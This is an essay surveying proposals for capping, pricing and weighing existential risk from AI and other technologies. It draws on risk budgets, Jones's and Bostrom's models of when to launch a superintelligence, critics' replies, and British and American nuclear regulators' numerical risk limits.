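Thorstad also objects that people alive today have little control over cumulative risk. They can make their own century safer, and perhaps the next few, but probably not the millionth. He concludes that existential risk is a problem of coordination between generations. This is a serious difficulty for Ord's budget, because any generation could use more than its share, enjoy the benefits and leave its successors with less. A guardian could stop this, but it would have to last for a very long time.

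A commenter on Thorstad's blog version of the argument, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, replied that two stages describe the problem better than one constant rate of risk. The commenter imagines someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving for a billion. The overall chance is then one in a million. If people today can affect only the first stage, they can raise the overall chance by 10^-8 by raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01%, without having to push the risk in every century down to a millionth.

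Thorstad answered that a constant rate may serve as a rough average when the risk doesn't vary much. He conceded that an average is misleading when most of the danger comes early, and makes the future look more valuable than it is. But he insisted that people who expect the risk to fall must argue for it, since on the usual account technology creates the risk and technology is advancing quickly. He said that assigning a probability to a model doesn't replace an argument.

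As the commenter points out, a small increase in the chance of very long survival needn't require enormous changes in this century's risk. But Thorstad is right that this arithmetic alone is no reason to believe in a safe second stage.

A guardian could also divide its budget into stages. Suppose it allowed a 9% risk over the next thousand years and a 1% risk over the following billion. The overall chance of survival would still be about 90%, but the limit for the first thousand years would be about 1 in 10,600 per year, almost 900,000 times looser than the constant limit for a billion years. The limit afterwards would be 1 in 100 billion per year. If that turned out to be unachievable, the guardian would have used most of its budget in the false hope of reaching it.

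### Trading risk like carbon

Four years before *The Precipice*, a LessWrong post called *Risk Contracts* (2016) proposed a risk budget that people could trade. Its author wrote it in 35 minutes and subtitled it "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World". The proposal is modeled on carbon permits, which let companies emit a set amount of carbon dioxide and can be sold to other companies, while total emissions stay under a limit. Somebody who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so after buying enough risk from other people.

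Each contract holder starts with a small allowance of risk, for example 5 × 10^-12. The holder subtracts the probability that each action will destroy the world, and the balance must never fall below zero. Anyone who transfers part of an allowance must first subtract the probability that the recipient will break the contract, since a breach counts as destroying the world. Anyone who creates an intelligent agent must give it an allowance on the same terms, so an AI that builds another AI must draw on its own allowance.

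In the discussion below the post, the author suggested giving each human alive in 2016 an initial allowance of 10^-15. For about 7.5 billion people, the total is 7.5 × 10^-6, or 1 in 133,000. If nobody issues more allowances, this total has to last for the rest of history. It is about 13,000 times smaller than the total in Ord's example. Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone, 1 in 1,000 over the next century, is more than a hundred times larger than the 2016 total.

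Such allowances wouldn't permit much risk. An AI with a budget of 5 × 10^-12 would use up the full allowances of 5,000 people. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity would use up those of a billion people, and seven such projects would leave almost nothing for anybody.

The author also works out how much safety work the rules would require from a chain of AIs, each of which builds the next. Suppose every AI passes on half of its budget, and one extra unit of safety work halves the chance that its successor will go wrong. The tenth AI then has to do about ten units of work and the hundredth about a hundred. The total grows with the square of the length of the chain, reaching 55 units after ten steps and 5,050 after a hundred. The budgets shrink from one AI to the next as the risks in Ord's example shrink from one century to the next, and their sum stays finite even if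 the chain never ends. If the first AI had a budget of 5 × 10^-12, though, the AI forty steps later would have to keep its successors' risk below 5 × 10^-24. Goertzel's Nanny, which is supposed to hand the world to a more intelligent AI, would need some rule like this for the budget to still apply after the handover.

### Whether surviving refills the budget

One commenter rejected the idea of a fixed budget and questioned why a risk that humanity has already survived should count against it. On Thursday, someone who plans to drive to see a film on Friday faces an extra 1 in 10 million chance of death. If they are home unharmed on Saturday, they have lost nothing and have a whole future to risk again. Similarly, a Russian roulette player faces an expected loss of a sixth of their future before pulling the trigger, but still has all of it if the gun doesn't fire.

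The author answered that a risk still counts even if humanity survives it, because the budget measures the share of possible futures that an action destroys, as judged beforehand.

The arithmetic supports the author. Suppose a guardian has to give humanity a 90% chance of survival, and it approves a project with a 5% risk, which humanity survives. The chance of surviving all later risks must now be at least 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, so the guardian can accept another 5.3% risk. That is only about 0.3 percentage points more than the 5% left in the original budget. If surviving restored the full 5% every time, the guardian could approve such projects forever, and the budget wouldn't limit the total risk. Humanity's chance of survival would be 60% over ten such projects and 0.6% over a hundred.

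But the commenter has found a real oddity. If a 5% risk was worth taking for some benefit last century, and humanity has as much to gain and lose as before, then the same risk should be worth taking for the same benefit now. Yet a guardian that had used up its budget would refuse a medicine it would once have approved, even though nothing had changed except its record of past risks. Ord's schedule softens this, because some of the budget always remains, but the allowance still shrinks for reasons unrelated to the medicine's merits. A guardian that cared only about expected value, and could calculate it reliably, would not need a budget.

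The author's best reply is that risks accumulate when many people act separately. Someone might think it reasonable to take a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. If a thousand people each took that risk, humanity's chance of survival would be about 37%. A shared budget prevents this, while leaving each person to weigh the harms and benefits doesn't.

That reply works for humans and for a world with many AIs, but it has less force for a single guardian, which could count everybody's losses itself. The guardian might still overestimate benefits, though, or approve a long series of trades that each seem balanced on their own but together leave the world with an annual risk of 1 in 85. A fixed cap on total risk would limit the damage, so it makes sense as a safeguard alongside a cost-benefit test, even for a single guardian.

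### Adding, measuring and choosing the total

The same commenter complained that the contracts add risks when they should multiply the chances of survival. If the risks are added, seven pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, with a spin of the cylinder before each, would use up 7/6 of a player's future. The real chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^7, or 72%. Counting the seven pulls as a single event would use up only 72%, so the total would depend on how people divided up their actions.

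The author replied, correctly, that the difference is negligible for small probabilities. For a total of 7.5 × 10^-6, addition overstates the risk by about four parts in a million. Even with a budget of 10%, many small risks that add up to 10% carry a true combined risk of about 9.5%, so addition errs toward caution. To be exact, a guardian could count a risk of q as −ln(1 − q). These values add up exactly, however anyone divides the actions.

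The complaint about measurement is much harder to answer. The commenter said that carbon dioxide is easy to measure, but that nobody can measure a 10^-12 chance of destroying the world, especially when the danger comes from conflict. For example, it is hard to tell whether threatening an opponent makes the end of the world more or less likely.

The author replied that an upper limit is enough. Rocket engineers calculate how often components will fail and add spares until the risk is acceptable, and an AI's designers could add modules that check its code for errors. If each module missed one error in 1,000 and the modules failed independently, four of them would reduce the chance of missing an error to 10^-12. But a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that defeated all four would make the real risk a million times higher than the calculated one. Another commenter gave the example of Long-Term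 Capital Management, a hedge fund whose models showed little risk until it collapsed, and added that such calculations encourage people to take risks that the model leaves out. The author's reasoning may work for random faults in a well-understood machine, but it doesn't work for war or a new kind of AI.

The critics also asked where the number came from. The author said that people would choose it arbitrarily. Somebody choosing between 10^-15 and 10^-12 per person would presumably want to know what benefit the extra risk would bring, and a budget by itself doesn't specify that.

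### Later proposals to price or cap existential risk

Charging for a risk is an alternative to capping it. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed this in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* for certain gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities in order to study them. They think existing methods work well for most laboratory accidents, which do only local harm. But if a pathogen could start a pandemic, even a very small chance of an accident might be unacceptable.

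In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI researcher Nate Soares makes the broader proposal that companies developing dangerous AI should pay everyone whose life they put at risk. They would have to pay in advance, since nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. A commenter estimated the premium by valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output, using a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, and dividing the cost into 77 yearly payments. AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year. Anybody whose actions had more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, which the commenter found absurd, though he allowed that his intuitions might be wrong.

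He also pointed out a loophole. A company that expected to own a tenth of the universe could offer humanity 1% of the universe instead of cash and carry on as before. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified, but he had meant to argue for the principle that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for the risk is a form of theft.

Unlike a budget, a charge doesn't cap the total risk. On the commenter's valuation, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe costs about $2 billion. If 10,000 projects each carried that risk and were worth more than the charge to their owners, they could all go ahead, creating a total risk of about 1%.

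*Secondary Risk Markets* considers who should set the price of a risk. Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she will break it and Carol thinks 9%, so Alice buys insurance from Bob for $51 and Carol's opinion has no effect. The paper proposes requiring Bob to offer bets on the accident, so that Carol could push the price up towards $70. This might improve the pricing of risk from rocket launches, but it fails for extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end. The paper also considers auctioning permits to train, say, three AIs a year, which would cap the number of AIs but not the risk. The permits would probably go to the companies that expected the largest profits, which needn't be the ones least likely to cause a disaster.

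*Extinction Bounties* focuses mainly on enforcement. It proposes huge fines for activities such as training a new frontier AI model, backed by insurance, and rewards for people who catch offenders. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, argues that markets don't price the danger properly and that governments should ask how each new technology affects the risk of extinction. Leigh doesn't propose a cap, a permit or a tax.

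Any charge for risk depends on which losses it counts. The $2 billion price for a one-in-a-million risk counts economic output but leaves out the value of human life. A commenter on *Risk Contracts* mentions a figure of $3 million per life from the judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*. For 8 billion people, that comes to $24 quadrillion, which would add $24 billion to the price. Counting the lives of future generations would raise it much further.

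## Weighing extinction risk against benefits to people now alive

A budget caps the total risk but doesn't determine which risks are worth taking. To judge that, a guardian has to express the chance of extinction and the benefit in the same units. Economists do this for ordinary dangers by measuring how much money people will give up for a slightly smaller chance of dying. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this method to an AI that would either make everyone much richer or kill them.

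### Growth against extinction

Jones starts from a typical American figure of $10 million per life, which means that people will pay about $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. For someone with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so Jones counts a year of life as worth about six years' consumption.

To work out how much extra consumption would make up for risking that life, he needs a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the graph of the function flattens as consumption rises. A number γ, the curvature, describes how quickly it flattens. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and log is the natural logarithm, then Jones's functions are

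γ = 1 (log utility): u = 6 + log c

γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c

γ = 3: u = 6.5 − 1/(2c^2)

All three utility functions assign a value of 6 to an average American life today and zero to death. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds another 0.69, without limit. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the second 0.25, and the total approaches 7 as consumption grows. An infinitely rich life would then be only a sixth better than an average American's life today. With γ = 3, it would be a twelfth better.

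In Jones's first model, each year of running the AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of extinction. (He says his risk figures are "completely made up".) Another year is worthwhile as long as

10% > 1% × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should therefore stop when v reaches 10. It starts at 6 and rises as they get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. With log utility it takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have run a cumulative risk of 33%. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, and the cumulative risk is 4%. With γ = 3 the risk is 2%.

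If the AI carried a 2% annual risk instead, people should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, they shouldn't switch the AI on at all. A guardian with log utility would accept either a one in three chance of extinction or none, depending on whether the annual risk was 1% or 2%, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell those apart in advance.

Jones's second model has a one-off risk. When people launch the AI, it either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 2% to 10% a year for good. Future welfare counts 2% less with each year that passes, half because people die and half because the planner prefers benefits sooner (after an allowance for births). With γ = 2, expected welfare is

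without the AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with the AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had infinite wealth. The second term subtracts the shortfall from that ceiling. Faster growth closes that shortfall sooner. The risk cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite at once, and one that halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cut-offs are:

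| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With log utility (γ = 1), infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economics literature focuses on γ above 1. With γ at 2 or more, higher consumption alone justifies a risk of at most about 7%, no matter how large the increase.

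Longer life justifies far more risk because its benefits have no such ceiling. If mortality halves, future welfare shrinks by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, which makes it worth a third more. That would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer.

A guardian would mostly weigh much smaller benefits, for which the curvature hardly matters. Near today's level of consumption, being 1% richer makes life about a sixth of 1% better under all three functions. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, a technology that made everyone permanently 1% richer would justify a one-off risk of about 1 in 600.

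Jones's planner counts people born later, so the calculation isn't purely person-affecting. But with a discount rate of 2% a year, half the value of a steady stream of welfare falls within the next 35 years. If the planner gives the distant future more weight, the cut-off for infinite consumption falls towards zero, as it would on the total view. But if the AI also halves mortality, the cut-off rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

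That last result depends on the only options being AI now or no AI ever. If people could build a safer AI a century later with the same medical benefits, nearly all of those generations would get the longer lives anyway. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall, and that his calculations apply once the risk can fall no further.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his earlier argument about astronomical waste, future generations outweighed everything else. He now argues that, for existing people, launching a superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

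The average person has about 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding. He supposes that a superintelligence could cure aging, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

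(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0)

Here m0 is a person's annual chance of dying without superintelligence, 1 in 40, and m1 is the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Someone with a constant annual chance m of dying can expect to live 1/m years, so q/m is life expectancy weighted by quality. The limit would rise to 98.6% if life after the launch were twice as good as before, and to 99.7% if it were ten times as good.

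The limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. For a technology that gave everyone one extra year, it would be 1 − 40/41, or 2.4%, and for one extra day it would be about 1 in 14,600. A guardian could therefore apply the formula to ordinary medicine without approving a risk anywhere near 97%.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

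People could also launch later, when safety research has made the system less dangerous. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date amounts to a rule to launch when the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and p is 18.6%.

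A guardian that followed this rule would launch a superintelligence with nearly a one in five chance of killing everybody, even though another ten years of research would bring the risk down to 6.5%. It would launch anyway because about 22% of the people now alive would die during those ten years. If the risk halved every year, the guardian would wait until it fell to 3.4%. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the guardian would launch with the risk at 69%.

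Bostrom then adds a discount of 3% a year, which makes the later centuries of a very long life count for little. The 40 remaining years are now worth 18 and the 1,400 are worth 33, so the limit for a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. He also adds risk aversion, in the form of a utility function that flattens as life gets longer. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these optimal delays:

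| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With 3% discount | With discount, life twice as good and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 31.7 years |

The guardian launches dangerous systems even in the versions that sound cautious. In the last column, a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and whose risk falls by 1% a year, still has a 47.9% chance of doing so when the guardian launches it.

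The risk aversion is mild. Bostrom uses γ = 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value extra years of life. He remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Someone with γ = 0.26 would also refuse the toss, but they would accept the gamble if the chance of death were just under 40%, while many people would presumably still refuse.

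In a more detailed model, researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. Suppose the system is five years from completion, launching today would carry a 20% risk, and safety research cuts that risk by 5% a year until completion and much faster just afterwards. The best pause after completion is then 9.4 months. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

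If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, the guardian should use test results as they come in to decide when to launch it. If the wait is again five years and the guardian has no idea whether the risk is nearer 1% or 99%, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, under the rule someone with five years to live should launch when it reaches 65%, while someone with 60 years should wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. Jones finds that poor people have more reason to gamble, since extra consumption benefits them more. A guardian that served "people now alive" would have to decide how to weigh these groups' interests against each other.

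The guardian could avoid some of the conflict between extinction risk and benefits to people now alive by letting medicine advance first. If medicine had already raised life expectancy to 400 years, the same rule would delay the launch until the risk fell to 1.7%. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom treats such breakthroughs as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. The complaint is fair, although Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays.

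Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each cohort may prefer to leave the launch to the next. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about this risk in a world with a single dominant actor, such as a guardian.

### What the 97% leaves out

Bostrom says his calculation is incomplete. He had planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations too, but dropped this because the paper was already too long, and he warns that other important factors would affect an overall judgement. When a reader attacked the 97% figure, he replied that it was meant to show only that, on the model's assumptions, a launch with any lower risk would increase life expectancy, not that such a risk was acceptable.

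In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström says he thinks Bostrom has made a case for rushing ahead while keeping the option of disowning it. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Bostrom writes that his models imply no particular policy, but he ends with a slogan about how fast to go, so it's easy to see why readers take his paper as advice.

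In a footnote, Bostrom explains that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, which makes the 97% harder to accept. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so this would be acceptable under the formula. Almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the original gamble is even worse, because it has a 97% chance of leaving nobody to have descendants.

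Bostrom has answered that deliberately killing part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress isn't, even when the numbers match. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, which the gamble avoids because it kills everyone or no one. These differences are real, but they depend on moral principles that the formula doesn't contain, so a guardian that followed only the formula would accept both bargains.

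How much does concern for the future change the result? Suppose a guardian values the existence of later generations as much as all the remaining years of people now alive. The condition becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 40) > 40 + 40

and the limit only falls from 97% to 94%. With the 3% discount, it falls from 44% to 28%. To get from 97% to 1%, later generations would have to count more than 3,000 times as much as the remaining lives of present people. The total view easily gives them that weight, since Bostrom's own estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth is over a million times today's population. Most people's concern for posterity is presumably somewhere in between, and the answer depends heavily on where.

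One LessWrong commenter said that choosing a person-affecting view settles the answer in advance, and that existing people care a great deal about the future of humanity. Another doubted that they do, citing falling birth rates and how little people will sacrifice to slow climate change. Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks governments behave more as if they served current citizens than as if they served all possible future people. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive has a happy life. That seems right, because the evidence about birth rates shows that people discount the future, and they can do that while still strongly wanting humanity to survive.

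Other commenters objected to counting only years of life and their quality. People want their children to live happily, some want to live in a world they can understand, and many don't want to live for centuries. Bostrom did consider people's feelings for their families, but he thinks they roughly cancel out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

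He assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, but one commenter pointed out that a failure could be worse than that. A superintelligence that obeyed only a few powerful people might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit would drop from 97% to 65%, even for a guardian that cared only about people now alive.

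Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree might be too much to ask, since nobody could then ever build a superintelligence, but he thinks its builders should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would take in exchange for living to 1,000, they would question your sanity before naming even 1%. He offers no survey to support this guess.

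Goertzel's Nanny would meet part of Häggström's demand, because it would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority opposed. A guardian could go further by asking people how much risk they would accept and accepting no more than that, even if life-expectancy calculations allowed it.

### When cost-benefit analysis demands caution

Concern for present people alone can also be a reason to spend heavily on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should do much more to prevent disasters even if future generations don't matter.

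They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, they get a risk of at least 17% over the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such an event would kill at least five-ninths of a population of 9 billion, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

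At Jones's $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or a quarter of the average American's annual consumption. Nobody could remove the whole risk, but cutting it by a tenth would still be worth $1,000 a year per person. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. Even if the true risk were a tenth as large, cutting it by a tenth would be worth $100 a year to each American, or about $34 billion a year for the country. The measures Shulman and Thornley list include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, and stricter laboratory safety.

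Shulman and Thornley object that arguments from future generations "overshoot". If the loss of those generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule cuts in risk, which voters would never accept. They claim that a policy guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first.

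That is plausible for governments deciding what to spend on vaccines and laboratories, because they have yet to take many worthwhile measures. It is much less plausible for a guardian deciding whether to launch a superintelligence, because the highest acceptable risk can be as high as 97% on the person-affecting view but is about one in a billion on the total view if the gain is superintelligence arriving a year earlier.

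They also argue that governments should fund some projects that would help the distant future but do little for people now alive, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization, to the extent that present people are willing to pay for them. A guardian could likewise count concern for posterity as one of the things that living people value.

A risk below the cut-off can still be too high if reducing it would save more lives than would be lost in the meantime. Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of killing everyone, which is below Jones's cut-off of 4.9%, and a year of further work would halve that chance. The work would save 160 million lives on average. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during the year, and a successful AI might not have saved all of them. The guardian should therefore wait, even if it counts only people now alive. Jones notes that his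 model leaves out spending on safety. In an earlier paper, he argued that as people get richer, it may be best to slow growth or direct more research towards saving lives.

### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

The same method applies to smaller projects. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths cost $80 billion, so the project should go ahead only if its benefits are worth more than that. The cost is proportional to the risk, so a one-in-a-billion chance would cost $80 million.

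The true world price would be lower, because $10 million is an American figure and people with less money can pay less for safety. Suppose the average person in the world consumes a quarter as much as the average American. With log utility, a year of life is worth 4.6 years' consumption, or about $46,000, and 40 years are worth $1.8 million. The price of the project falls to about $15 billion, and a more curved utility function would lower it further.

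These figures also imply that endangering a poor person costs less than endangering a rich one, which is an ugly principle for a machine meant to protect everybody. For medical projects, the guardian could compare lives with lives instead of using money. A vaccine that saved 400,000 people would then justify an extinction risk of up to 400,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 20,000. If the vaccine gave each of them only five more years, instead of the 40 that an average person would lose in an extinction, the limit would be 1 in 160,000. Both limits are thousands of times higher than the one in a billion that the total view allows for reaching the stars a year sooner.

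Any such price treats a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies as no worse than 8,000 separate deaths. Jones makes the same assumption, on the grounds that each person's chance of dying is the same either way. He adds that many people think extinction is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, and that this view could lead to lower cut-offs.

Small risks would also add up across approvals. A thousand vaccines that each saved 400,000 people and carried the full 1 in 20,000 risk of extinction would together save 400 million lives and create about a 5% chance of killing everyone.

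## How nuclear and aviation regulators set their numbers

Nuclear and aviation regulators have been deciding for decades how much risk of disaster to accept, and several have published their limits as probabilities. They mostly based these limits on risks that people already live with, and didn't try to estimate the value of humanity's future.

### Starr and "how safe is safe enough?"

In 1969 the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. In his *Science* article "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", he assumed that society had already reached a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, driving and flying, and compared them with each activity's benefit per person in dollars.

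He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, as from things that others impose on them, such as a reactor upwind of their home. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

The weak point is the assumption that people approve of the risks they put up with. They may not know about a danger, or they may be unable to afford to avoid it. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many of the existing risks were too high. They would tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, as Starr had found, but also from familiar ones and ones they felt they could control.

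If past behaviour doesn't settle how safe is safe enough, somebody has to choose, and the choice is political. Starr accepted this, according to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others, and he saw experts with the power to decide as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now choose their own levels of acceptable risk. The same complaint would apply to a guardian that chose its own limit, however good its estimates were.

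### Britain's two limits and the duty between them

Britain's numbers came out of a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992, when it noted that the approach was spreading to other major industrial risks. It cautioned that the same limits need not apply everywhere, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. In 2001, HSE extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

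HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* summarizes the framework's three regions for sites that handle dangerous chemicals. The top region is unacceptable and the bottom one is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that people will live with a risk for the sake of the benefits, without necessarily being happy with it, provided somebody is keeping it under control.

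For a member of the public, the unacceptable region begins at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the broadly acceptable region lies below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the same two figures for the British nuclear industry today.

HSE based the upper figure on its limit for workers, which it set at 1 in 1,000 per year, close to the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000. Starr's factor of 1,000 would have given 1 in a million. HSE's limit was also about the same as an average person's annual chance of dying on the roads. Britain then had around 5,000 road deaths a year in a population of about 57 million, which is 1 in 11,400.

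The lower figure comes from comparing the risk with all causes of death. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying is about 1 in 100 per year. An extra risk of 1 in a million per year raises that by a hundredth of one percent, which HSE considers too small for most people to worry about.

Between the two limits, whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a rockfall. The test deliberately favours safety, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require no further reductions once the cost exceeded the benefit. In evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested that a precaution might be justified at a cost of up to twice its benefit where the risk to the public was low, and up to ten times where it was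 high.

Suppose that a chemical works exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death each, which is within the limit but not far below it. A new safety system would halve that risk for 20 years. On average it would save

1,000 × 1/40,000 × 20 = 0.5 lives

If a life is valued at £2 million, roughly the figure British government departments use, the benefit is £1 million. With a factor of ten, the owner would have to install the system unless it cost more than £10 million. If the risk had started at 1 in 500,000, the same system would save only 0.02 lives, worth £40,000. With a factor of two, the owner could refuse to spend more than £80,000.

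A guardian that followed this framework wouldn't forbid a vaccine over a one-in-a-quadrillion risk, because HSE doesn't usually press for more precautions once a risk is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE doesn't normally accept risks above the upper limit, even for a large benefit. Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, said "The Commission is not against risk" when he introduced the 2001 version, according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

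### The American safety goals

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents since 1954 without defining it. At first nobody could have put a number on it, because engineers had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Before then, they planned for a list of plausible accidents and added generous safety margins.

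In 1976 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested an interim limit of 1 in a million per reactor per year on the chance of a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Three years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better.

The advisers produced the first full draft in 1980. They treated choosing the criteria as mainly a social and political task, separate from the technical task of estimating risks. For each risk they proposed an upper limit and a lower goal, much as HSE later did. They based some of their numbers on coal, nuclear power's main competitor. Pollution from a coal-fired plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so the advisers proposed a limit of 10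 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, with a goal of fewer than two.

The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death that its neighbours already face. For sudden deaths, the comparison is with all other accidents, and the neighbours are people within a mile of the site boundary. For cancer, it is with all other causes of cancer, within ten miles. In the United States of the 1980s, the annual risk of accidental death was about 1 in 2,000 and the annual risk of death from cancer about 1 in 500. The goals therefore work out at

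0.001 × 1/2,000 = 5 × 10^-7 per year for sudden death

0.001 × 1/500 = 2 × 10^-6 per year for cancer

The NRC thought 0.1% low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits from many industries, notes that regulators have never updated the background rates behind the two figures.

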